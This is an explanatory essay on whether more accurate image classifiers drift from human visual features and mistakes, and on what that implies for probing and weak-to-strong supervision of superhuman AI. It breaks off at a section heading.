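# Whether vision models' divergence from human perception threatens human-labelable concepts in superhuman AI

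## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "dog" or "chair". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train by showing them many photographs and adjusting their internal weights until their answers improve. They are usually tested on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs that people have labelled. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested hundreds of models on a version of ImageNet and found four that labelled the photographs more accurately than a panel of five people. They also report that the most accurate models base their decisions on different image features (properties of the picture, such as a texture, an outline or a watermark) than people do.

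That finding matters outside vision science because some proposals for keeping very capable AI systems under human control assume that the systems divide the world into roughly the categories people use. If rising accuracy makes a model's categories less like human ones, those proposals may fail. Image recognition is a sensible place to look for early signs of this because some models have already outperformed people on at least one image recognition test.

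### How labels reach a model's categories

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers. The first layer computes new numbers from the grid, and each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, often through dozens of layers. The vector of numbers that a layer produces is the model's representation of the photograph at that layer, and the last layer converts such a vector into a score for each category. For a concept such as "dog", the relevant question is whether the whole vector differs in some regular way between photographs of dogs and all other photographs, even if no single number in it stands for anything a person could name.

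Researchers test for such a difference with a probe. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on the insides of neural networks, describes three steps: gathering examples that vary in the quality of interest, running them through the model and recording the representations, and training a second model to predict the quality from those representations. In a linear probe, the second model is one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the representation, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a single number, and labels the photograph "dog" when the result is positive. Training fits $w$ and $b$ to human labels and leaves the original model unchanged. If the probe then sorts new photographs correctly, "dog" is decodable from the representation.

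Alain and Bengio introduced this tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. The probe is deliberately simple because a big, flexible one could learn to recognise dogs on its own from almost any encoding of the picture. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also warns that complex probes may pick up features the network does not use.

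Weak-to-strong supervision was developed for a different problem. Companies train AI assistants partly on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI considered an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any human could judge reliably. To study the problem in advance, they used a small model in place of the human. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on these "weak" labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model was nearly always more accurate than the small one, but usually less accurate than the same large model trained on correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the small model and the large model trained on correct labels that training on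 weak labels closes. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds a filter that predicts which weak labels are right. With this filter, training on weak labels matched training on correct labels in tests on world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games.

Burns and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to what it had already learned. A model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge rather than teach the task.

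Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this idea for two-layer networks. In their set-up, an input $x$ has $d$ dimensions, and the right answer on a task depends only on the component of $x$ along one direction, $\theta$. Pretraining has given the strong model a smaller subspace $V$, of $s$ dimensions, that contains $\theta$, but the model still has to find $\theta$ within it. If the weak model is accurate enough, training the strong model on its outputs brings a substantial share of the relevant units close to $\theta$ in about $s^{3/2}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, however large $d$ is. The proof assumes that $\theta$ lies in $V$, so it doesn't cover concepts that pretraining left out.

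Both methods use human labels to pick out one of the many distinctions that the model's representation makes available. The labels cover a tiny fraction of the photographs a model could be given, and the representation largely determines how the distinction extends to the rest. If the model makes no distinction close to the human one, the labels can't pick it out. Retraining the whole network could still build the distinction from scratch, but the supervisor's labels would then have to be good enough to teach it to the model, rather than just identify it.

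### The argument in four claims

Call a category human-labelable if people can apply it to examples consistently enough to supply training labels. "Dog" and "chair" qualify easily. The worry about such concepts runs as follows:

1. As vision models become more accurate, they diverge from people in the image features they rely on and in the mistakes they make.
2. A model that diverges from people in features and mistakes also diverges from them in categories.
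3. Weak-to-strong supervision and probing need the model to share the categories of the people who supply the labels.
4. The divergence continues into superhuman systems, meaning systems more skilful than the best people at the tasks where those people must supervise them.

If all four are true, the two methods fail on the systems for which researchers want them. Experimenters can measure features and mistakes directly, but they have to infer categories from them, and differences in features and mistakes may or may not mean that the categories differ. Two birdwatchers may mean the same bird by "wren" even if one knows it by its song and the other by its cocked tail. A third, who goes by the hedge where it nests, will eventually turn out to mean something else.

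### Who has argued this way

In an online exchange about Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter of January 2020, a commenter took the mistakes of neural networks as evidence that their categories differ from ours. Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they took up the concepts humans use. He thought systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still think in terms humans understand, and only later ones would find better concepts that are alien to us. The commenter objected that neural networks had reached roughly human performance on ImageNet, so if abstractions belonged to the world and not to the human mind, the networks should fail where people fail. The commenter pointed to a collection of natural photographs that classifiers get wrong and judged that most of the errors did not look like human ones, but granted that some did, such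 as labeling a dark, shiny stone a sea lion.

The reply conceded that these networks had strange high-level abstractions but blamed the test, ImageNet, which is narrow enough for a network to do well on it with bad concepts. It added that in their lower layers the same networks had recognisable detectors for edges, curves and colours. The commenter objected that if the concepts were merely bad, for lack of data or computing power, small children ought to have similarly bad ones. A network whose concepts differed from a child's without being uniformly better or worse would show that more than one set of concepts is possible at a given level of ability. The commenter also thought that even a small fraction of alien concepts would make a system much harder to align with human wishes.

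Shah noted that his picture resembled an earlier one. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described a curve of how interpretable models are as they grow more capable. He attributed it to Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In this account, very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones are messy because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity the concepts grow crisper. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than its predecessor AlexNet. Around human level the trend stops, and models move on to concepts that are still crisp but "now quite alien". Hubinger cautioned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The rising part of the curve was supported by an example, but the turn at human level was a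 hypothesis about models that nobody had yet inspected.

Leo Gao, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, reached a similar expectation in 2023 without using vision data. His post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* starts from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose AI sees the same camera and laser readings as its human operator but makes much better guesses about the objects that produced them. Gao imagines a model that predicts future camera frames, and a person in the scene who decides which things are trees. The model will probably learn the person's procedure for saying "tree", because that helps to predict what the person does. But that procedure would also label a good enough fake as a tree. Whether something is actually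 a tree is less useful for predicting people and may not even be well defined. Gao expects the model's ontology, the set of categories in which it describes the world, to drift further from the human one as capability grows. On his account, the model may keep the category that people can label but lack the one they care about. He offers this as an intuition, and much of his remaining optimism rests on the chance that some abstractions are universal.

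Three Google DeepMind researchers, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), give the most developed statement of the worry in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and add that even the concepts in the overlap would probably differ on close inspection. They reject the view that scale will close the gap. They argue that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. Their examples come from board games. In game two of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move, and people have yet to work out the general idea behind it. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four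 top grandmasters.

In both cases, a machine gained concepts that people lacked. The argument in four claims also requires that the machine lose or distort the human concepts. A chess program can learn a concept no grandmaster has had and still represent king safety. Hewitt and colleagues cite work that found correlates of king safety in chess engines.

The natural abstraction hypothesis weighs against this worry. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three parts. First, the physical world abstracts well, meaning that only a small summary of a system's details matters to things far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of minds and machines will learn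 approximately the same ones. Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim and said that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. *Natural Latents* (2025) has since advanced the theory. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and proves that under certain conditions, which need to hold only approximately, one agent's variables must translate into the other's. If human categories meet such conditions, a model could use quite different image features from the ones people use and still learn the same concept of "tree".

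### Three senses of having the concept "dog"

People on both sides of this dispute speak of a model "having" a concept, and they do not always mean the same thing.

The weakest sense is that "dog" is decodable. A researcher freezes the model, trains a linear probe on its representations of photographs with and without dogs, and finds that the probe sorts new photographs correctly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that such a success shows that the representation carries information correlated with the label. If every dog in the training set stood on a lawn, the probe may have learned to detect lawns instead. Similarly, probes trained on language models to tell true sentences from false ones did badly once researchers added negations, which suggests that they had learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the training sentences. If every probe that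 anyone tries fails, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that the information is absent.

In a more demanding sense, a model has a human concept only if it also relates that concept to others as people do. People group dogs with wolves more readily than with chairs, and they treat poodles and terriers as kinds of dog. A model might lack this arrangement even though a probe can easily read "dog" from it. For example, it might have a hundred tight clusters, one for each breed, with no looser cluster around them. A footnote in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a real case of this, in which some image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for the same thing in language models by letting a probe find each model's own categories and then comparing them with those of linguists. Some matched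 well, such as people in one model and dates in another, but both models split the core roles in a sentence, roughly who did what to whom, into many finer classes.

Finally, a model may use the concept to make decisions, which decodability does not establish. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed in a controlled synthetic test that networks can encode incidental information that doesn't help with their task. A network that sorts photographs into "indoors" and "outdoors" might encode "dog" in a perfectly decodable form without it ever affecting an answer. To check whether the model uses the concept, a researcher has to alter the part of the representation that the probe decodes as "dog" and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires such use before a network counts as representing a concept at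 all. Some part of the network must respond when the concept is present and also play the concept's functional role.

Herrmann and Levinstein drew comparable distinctions for beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They require a belief representation to be accurate, coherent with related beliefs, uniform across subject areas, and used by the model, and they argue that accuracy or coherence alone is too easy to satisfy. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies these standards to emotions in language models and finds no counterpart to accuracy, because an emotion is not correct or incorrect about the world as a belief is. Accuracy is easier to judge for "dog", because people can check the label against the photograph.

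The differences matter because the argument uses the word "categories" both in inferring divergence and in describing what supervision needs. A mistake is a decision, so unusual mistakes are primarily evidence about what a model uses to decide. A linear probe can succeed on a concept that the model never uses. Suppose a classifier no longer uses "dog" as people do when it makes decisions, but a probe can still read "dog" from its representation. The inference from mistakes to categories would then be right about use. The probe would still work for a researcher who only wanted to find the dogs, but it would be much less useful for explaining the model's decisions. For the worry to hold, divergence in features and mistakes has to undermine the concept in the particular sense that a supervision method relies on, and it has to keep doing so in systems far more capable than the classifiers measured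 so far.

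## Do more accurate vision models rely on different image features from people?

Most of the evidence that more accurate vision models rely on different image features from people comes from one group centred on Brown University. In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of image classifiers with primate vision, using two sets of recordings from monkey neurons and a large collection of human judgements about which parts of a photograph matter for recognising what it shows. On all three datasets, resemblance to primates rose with accuracy at first, then fell among the most accurate models.

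The human judgements are direct evidence about image features, but the brain recordings are only indirect evidence, because a model's activity can diverge from a brain's for reasons unrelated to which parts of the image the model relies on.

### Predicting neurons from a model's activations

The neurons sit in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the primate visual system important for recognising objects. To measure neural alignment, researchers show a monkey some images and record how strongly each neuron fires. They run the same images through a network, take the representation $h$ at one layer, and fit a linear regression that predicts the response of neuron $j$ as $\hat{y}_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on held-out images. Researchers usually divide it by a noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation possible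 given that a neuron's response to the same image varies. They repeat this for every layer and keep the best score.

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, applies this procedure to models that anyone can submit. For years, more accurate classifiers also predicted IT better, and many neuroscientists hoped that progress in computer vision would automatically give them better models of the brain. Linsley and colleagues report that this trend held until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best models explained roughly half the variance in the neurons' responses. Past that point, alignment fell as accuracy rose. Their trend lines follow the best-aligned models at each level of accuracy, so the claim is more about how brain-like a model of a given accuracy can be than about the average model. Submitters also use pseudonyms, which makes it hard to know how they trained their models.

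The same group had used the second set of recordings in an earlier paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023). They had seen the downward trend in three IT datasets on Brain-Score and wanted to explain it. They used an experiment in which two monkeys saw each photograph many times in different positions, so that each part of it fell at some point within the area the neurons respond to. This gave a heatmap of which parts of each photograph excited the neurons. Across 135 networks, the more accurate ones again predicted the neurons less well. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%.

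The heatmaps also suggested a reason. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects, and surroundings that usually go with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. This neural evidence does bear on image features, but it is thin, because each monkey saw only 14 photographs and the 95 recorded neurons came from patches of cortex that specialise in faces, which are not an ImageNet category. Linsley and colleagues replied in the 2023 paper that the same trend appears in the Brain-Score recordings, whose neurons respond to objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used much larger recordings, scoring 162 models against responses to 22,248 object photographs at 298 reliable IT recording sites in two monkeys.

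For the 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues repeated the heatmap analysis on a larger collection of models from TIMM, a public library of computer vision models spanning a decade, all in one standard format. Every model they used was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Alignment peaked with TResNet, a version of a standard network redesigned to run fast on graphics processors. EVA-02, a 2023 model and one of the most accurate in the set, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The downturn in alignment also appeared when they measured accuracy on the original ImageNet or on harder variants of it.

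### What counts as human accuracy

The five-person panel that four of these models outperformed comes from an earlier study. Ordinary ImageNet scoring accepts only one label per photograph, so a person or model that names another object in the picture is marked wrong. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues published a multilabel version that accepts every correct answer, and they tested the panel on it in a year-long experiment. Linsley and colleagues found that 111 TIMM models, or 30% of the set, scored within the confidence interval around the human result on this version. The four that scored above it all belong to the EVA family.

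"Human level" here means statistically indistinguishable from five particular people at sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, many of which (dog breeds, for instance) most people could not name. Errors in ImageNet's labels also complicate comparisons at the top of the scale. A network with 70% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is weak by the standards of the TIMM library, and less than a third of that library reaches the human range, so the downturn on Brain-Score seems to begin well before models match people. This casts some doubt on the idea that models resemble people until they match human accuracy and diverge only afterwards.

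### Comparing where people and models look

In 2016 Ullman and colleagues found that removing a few pixels from a small picture could make it suddenly unrecognisable to people, while the networks of the time showed no such sharp drop. Their dataset was tiny, so the Brown group built an online game, ClickMe, to collect comparable data for ImageNet at scale. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas shown to a neural network, which has to identify the object as quickly as possible. In an earlier version, Clicktionary, both players were people, which gave more reliable data but covered only 200 photographs. Pooling the players' clicks gives each pixel a probability of being clicked, and these probabilities form a feature-importance map. ClickMe has produced maps for 196,499 photographs. Players tend to mark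 the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and mostly ignore the surroundings.

A network cannot play the game, so researchers compute its map from a gradient. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for a category given the photograph $x$, the gradient

$$g(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$$

contains, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large values are the ones to which the decision is most sensitive. In 2022, Fel, Felipe and colleagues, in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, computed these maps for 84 networks and correlated each one with the human map of the same photograph. They divided the result by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two randomly chosen halves of the players, so that a score of 100% would mean agreeing with people as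 well as people agree with one another.

The best standard network, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Agreement declined among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as a deliberately crude network with 63% accuracy. There was a similar trade-off between accuracy and agreement on Clicktionary's maps.

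A control in the same paper makes these numbers harder to interpret. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so the average of all the ClickMe maps is a blob in the centre. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with individual human maps better than this blob did, even though the blob is the same for every photograph. A low score may therefore mean that a network relies on a specific feature that people ignore, such as a watermark, or just that its gradient is scattered and noisy.

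Linsley and colleagues updated the comparison in 2025 with newer models. This time the closest match to the human maps came from a ResNet50 that had gone through adversarial training, in which engineers make tiny changes to the training images, chosen to fool the network, and train it to give the right answer anyway. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human ones. More accurate models did much worse, and their maps often highlighted background textures, overall image statistics and even printed labels. But adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels, and a gradient map measures that sensitivity. Some of this model's lead could therefore come from having a cleaner gradient, rather than from recognising objects in a more human way.

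### What gradient maps can and cannot reveal

A gradient map shows which regions of an image a classifier's output is most sensitive to. If the map for "ox" highlights the grass, that is good evidence that the grass affects the answer. But the map does not show which property of a region matters. Two networks might both be sensitive to a dog's head, one because of the outline of the ears and the other because of the texture of the fur, and their maps could look much the same.

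The gradient also describes only very small changes. If a dog's face makes a network so confident that slight changes to the face barely move the score, the gradient there is close to zero, even though covering the whole face would change the answer. Researchers also have to decide how to smooth the map and what to differentiate with respect to. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) used ClickMe to test a classifier built on a pretrained network that compresses images. Gradients taken back to the pixels might have reflected mainly the compressor, so the researchers redefined the map in terms of the compressed code.

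The human maps are also limited because they record what players think will help a partner, and people may use the background without noticing it. A player who clicks on a shovel's blade is giving an opinion about which part of the image is useful, whereas the gradient comes from the network's actual computation. This difference in what the maps measure could explain some of the disagreement between them.

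Fel and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a behavioural experiment. They took the 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of them of animals, and hid all but a chosen share of the most important pixels, from 1% to 100%, behind visual noise. Then 199 people had 550 milliseconds to look at a picture and decide whether it contained an animal, and the networks made the same decision. This measures how quickly accuracy grows as the important parts appear, without depending on gradients. The trade-off appeared again: the crude network with 63% accuracy on ImageNet had the most human-like curve, while a modern vision transformer needed to see more of the important pixels than people did to reach a comparable share of its full performance. Pictures with most of their pixels replaced by noise are unlike anything in ordinary training data, which may handicap some networks more than others.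 Still, finding the same trend with two quite different methods makes it less likely that the trend is an artefact of gradients.

### Searching for a cause among design choices

To find what might explain accurate models' apparent drift away from people, Linsley and colleagues split the TIMM models at the turning point into a less accurate and a more accurate group. They ran an analysis of variance on each group to estimate how much of the difference in scores was associated with each of several factors. These included the type of architecture, the number of layers and parameters, the size of the input image, whether the model was trained only on ImageNet or also on much larger collections from the internet, and accuracy itself.

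Neural alignment correlated with ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data among the less accurate models, but no design choice explained it among the more accurate ones. The pattern was similar for agreement with ClickMe. Linsley, Feng and Serre conclude that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those that govern primate vision.

The null result is weak support for that conclusion. Splitting the models by accuracy narrows the range of accuracy within each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The factors are also coarse, and they leave out how long a model trained and how engineers cropped and distorted its training images. The models are not independent samples either, since many are variants of a few popular designs.

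Even a perfect null result would show only that the listed choices do not explain which of the accurate models are more brain-like, not that accuracy causes the divergence. Something that most of the newer models share could produce both the higher accuracy and the divergence. For example, developers have spent years adjusting training recipes to gain a little more accuracy on ImageNet. If those adjustments favor cues peculiar to ImageNet's photographs, accuracy and reliance on those cues will rise together, and a model that became equally accurate in some other way might not diverge in the same way. Fel and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022 and thought it as likely as the idea that networks had found superhuman strategies.

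### Training a model to use human features

The better test is to intervene: make a network use the features people use, and see whether its accuracy suffers. Fel and colleagues did this with a method they call the neural harmonizer. To the usual classification error, $L_{\text{class}}$, harmonisation adds a penalty for disagreement between the network's gradient map $g$ and the ClickMe map $\phi$ of the same photograph:

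$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\lVert \, z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\rVert^2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so that the maps have to agree in broad outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which removes differences in overall strength, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts, which matter most. The last term is a standard penalty on large values of the network's weights $\theta$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms. Photographs without a human map contribute only to the usual terms.

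Harmonising four well-known networks increased their agreement with ClickMe. The vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, nearly twice the score of the best ordinary network, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two others also improved on both measures. The fourth, EfficientNetB0, became much more human-like while its accuracy barely changed.

Training networks to match human maps changed more than the gradients that the penalty rewards, judging by two tests that played no part in the training. In the experiment with partly hidden animals, the harmonised transformer used the visible pixels much as people did. And in 2023, Linsley and colleagues harmonised six networks and found that they predicted the activity of the monkeys' IT neurons significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks, though they still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

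This is probably the most informative result in this line of work for the worry about superhuman AI. If high accuracy required alien features, forcing a network to use human ones should have made it less accurate, and it did not. At the levels of accuracy tested, the divergence comes from how people train the networks, and training them differently can largely remove it. It is less clear what happens at higher levels of accuracy. None of the harmonised networks belonged to the EVA family, and Fel and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain a model as large as CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. A constraint that helps a mid-sized network, perhaps by steering it away from misleading backgrounds, could still hold back a system that has found useful evidence people can't see.

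### Studies that find no decline

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided the main weakness of comparing ready-made models, which differ from each other in many ways at once. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying size, architecture and amount of data in a controlled way. They then scored them on Brain-Score recordings from four visual areas, including the IT recordings behind the original downturn (168 electrodes and 2,560 images), and fitted curves for alignment $S$ as a function of training compute $C$, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations:

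$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Neural alignment levels off at 0.48 and does not fall. Behavioural alignment, which here means how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates, keeps rising towards a perfect score. It rises slowly, though: with an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. The same split appeared in networks trained without labels. (Agreement on individual mistakes is a stricter measure than similar overall confusions, and it needs separate treatment.)

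Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that similarity to the brain kept increasing with longer training and larger models. They compared DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from unlabelled images, with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. Eight people were recorded with fMRI, which measures blood flow in the brain, and four with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing. Similarity was also higher for networks trained on everyday photographs than for those trained on satellite or microscope images. The effect of size was consistent but small. The average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

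A newer result contradicts the downturn more directly. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same fMRI dataset as Raugel and colleagues and found that classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted human brain responses better. Their main analysis covers ConvNeXt models and a region of visual cortex that responds to bodies. Most ConvNeXt networks are more than 70% accurate, which is the range where alignment with monkey IT is supposed to fall. The relationship weakened but remained statistically significant when they added three other architectures.

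| Study | Brain data | Models | Trend at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Monkey IT neurons | Hundreds of ready-made classifiers | Falls as accuracy rises |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Monkey neurons, four visual areas | Over 600 trained under controlled conditions | Levels off with compute |
| Raugel and colleagues | Human fMRI and MEG | Eight DINOv3 variants | Rises slightly with size |
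| Yu and colleagues | Human fMRI | Mainly ConvNeXt | Rises with accuracy |

### Why the results disagree

Looking at brain regions separately resolves some of the conflict. In the study by Raugel and colleagues, larger models improved in alignment mainly with frontal regions such as Brodmann area 44, far from the visual cortex. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, size made a difference only among the smallest models. Average alignment across the whole brain can therefore rise while alignment with visual cortex stays the same. fMRI also pools the activity of many neurons, so it could miss a change in what individual cells in IT respond to.

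The studies also compared different models. Yu and colleagues mostly compared members of one family that differ in size and training data, while the TIMM collection spans ten years of changing architectures and training recipes. Alignment could rise with scale within each family and still fall from one generation of recipes to the next, in which case both findings would be right. Training data could also help explain the difference. DINOv3 was trained without labels, but every TIMM model in the 2025 analysis was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, which rewards using any cue that predicts those labels.

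Selecting the best layer also complicates the comparison, because deeper networks offer more layers to choose from, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. This should raise the scores of the newer, deeper models, so it is unlikely to explain their decline. But the score may describe a middle layer, well before the one that produces the category. Gokce and Schrimpf chose layers using networks trained on the full dataset, kept the same choice for networks trained on less, and confirmed their scores on private data. Yu and colleagues instead reduced each model's output to its 300 main dimensions before fitting anything, which discards information that other studies let the regression use.

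The deepest problem is the regression itself, because a weighted sum of a network's thousands of activations can imitate a neuron for many different reasons. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 models against fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. When scored by regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region, so the score could not detect further improvement. A different measure, which checks whether pairs of videos that produce similar activity in the model also do so in the brain, still left room for improvement, but very different models tied for first in most regions.

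Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Each region of the human brain resembles the other regions to different degrees, and this pattern is stable from person to person. A model that truly resembled V1 should show the same pattern as V1, and should not predict much later stages of vision as well as it predicts V1. All the models fell short of human brains on this test, and the V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores on the standard measures, did poorly for most regions. The researchers suggest that a model can predict the brain very well without working like one.

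Other recent work supports their caution. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found cases in which a trained network and one with random weights predicted human visual cortex responses about equally well but captured different dimensions of them. When *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limited the regression to a handful of model units per neuron, trained networks were easier to distinguish from random ones. If a standard score sometimes barely separates trained networks from untrained ones, a modest rise or fall in that score among highly trained networks is weak evidence about how they process images.

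The evidence that neural alignment has levelled off is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has declined. Linsley, Feng and Serre themselves describe the trend as a plateau that in some cases becomes a decline. The contrary studies did not test the findings from feature-importance maps, because they measured only brain activity or behaviour. Those findings still rest largely on one group's datasets and on an imperfect method for identifying the features a network uses, but they held up in ClickMe, in Clicktionary and in the experiment with hidden pixels. It is reasonable to accept that more accurate ImageNet classifiers have tended to rely on different image features from people, although a change in training largely reversed this in the networks where researchers tried it.

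## Do more accurate vision models make different mistakes from people?

Mistakes are easier to measure than image features. An experimenter shows a person and a model the same pictures and checks whether they get the same ones wrong. This avoids the choices of layer, regression and gradient that complicate the other comparisons. If more accurate models have become less like human vision, as the feature-importance maps suggest, we would expect their mistakes to become less like people's too.

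Counting shared failures isn't enough, because two accurate observers will agree on most pictures however differently they work. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, to two lists of right and wrong answers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

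Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement, $p_{\text{exp}}$, is the share their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated. For a model with accuracy $p$ and a person with accuracy $q$, it is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. A kappa of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they share no more failures than expected by chance.

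### Why a very accurate model must score low

Suppose a person and a model each label 95 of 100 photographs correctly, and three of the five errors each makes are on the same photographs. They are both wrong on 3 and both right on 93, so the observed agreement is 0.96. The expected agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and kappa is $0.055 / 0.095$, or about 0.58. With so few errors, a single photograph can change kappa a lot. It would be 0.37 with two shared errors and 0.79 with four.

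Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 photographs right and a person gets 80. Even if the model's one error is also the person's, they agree on only 81 photographs. The agreement expected by chance is 0.794, so kappa is $0.016 / 0.206$, or about 0.08. The model made no mistake that the person didn't make, but its score is close to chance because it avoided 19 of the person's errors.

The same limit holds in general. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, rewrite kappa in terms of $r$, the share of pictures that both observers get right:

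$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

If the model is the more accurate of the two, $r$ can't exceed the person's accuracy $q$. Setting $r = q$ gives the highest kappa the model can reach:

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2q(1 - p)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa with a person at 80% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

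Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that the last row holds for any level of human accuracy. Kappa is 0 if only one observer is perfect and undefined if both are. Some of the divergence in mistakes at high accuracy is therefore arithmetic, and would appear even if a model worked exactly as people do but made fewer mistakes.

Klein and colleagues also explain kappa more intuitively, using a model that copies a person's results on some pictures, failing where the person fails, and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results copied. Otherwise, it equals that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the two accuracies. A 99% accurate model can copy at most 5% of the results of a person who scores 80%, because a fifth of the copied results are errors and the model makes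 only one error in 100. Multiplying 5% by the factor for these accuracies, 1.55, again gives a maximum kappa of 0.08.

They recommend using pictures hard enough that people get half of them wrong. The factor is then 1, so kappa equals the copied share for any model. They warn that without that balance, a model that outperforms people may look less human just because it is more accurate. Choosing pictures this way makes kappa easier to interpret, but a model's accuracy still limits how high kappa can go. Against a person who is right half the time, a 99% accurate model can't score above 0.02.

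Estimates of error consistency are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures, roughly the size of the gap earlier work reported between people and machines. They suggest testing each observer on at least 1,000 pictures, with an accuracy of around 75%.

### The standard test

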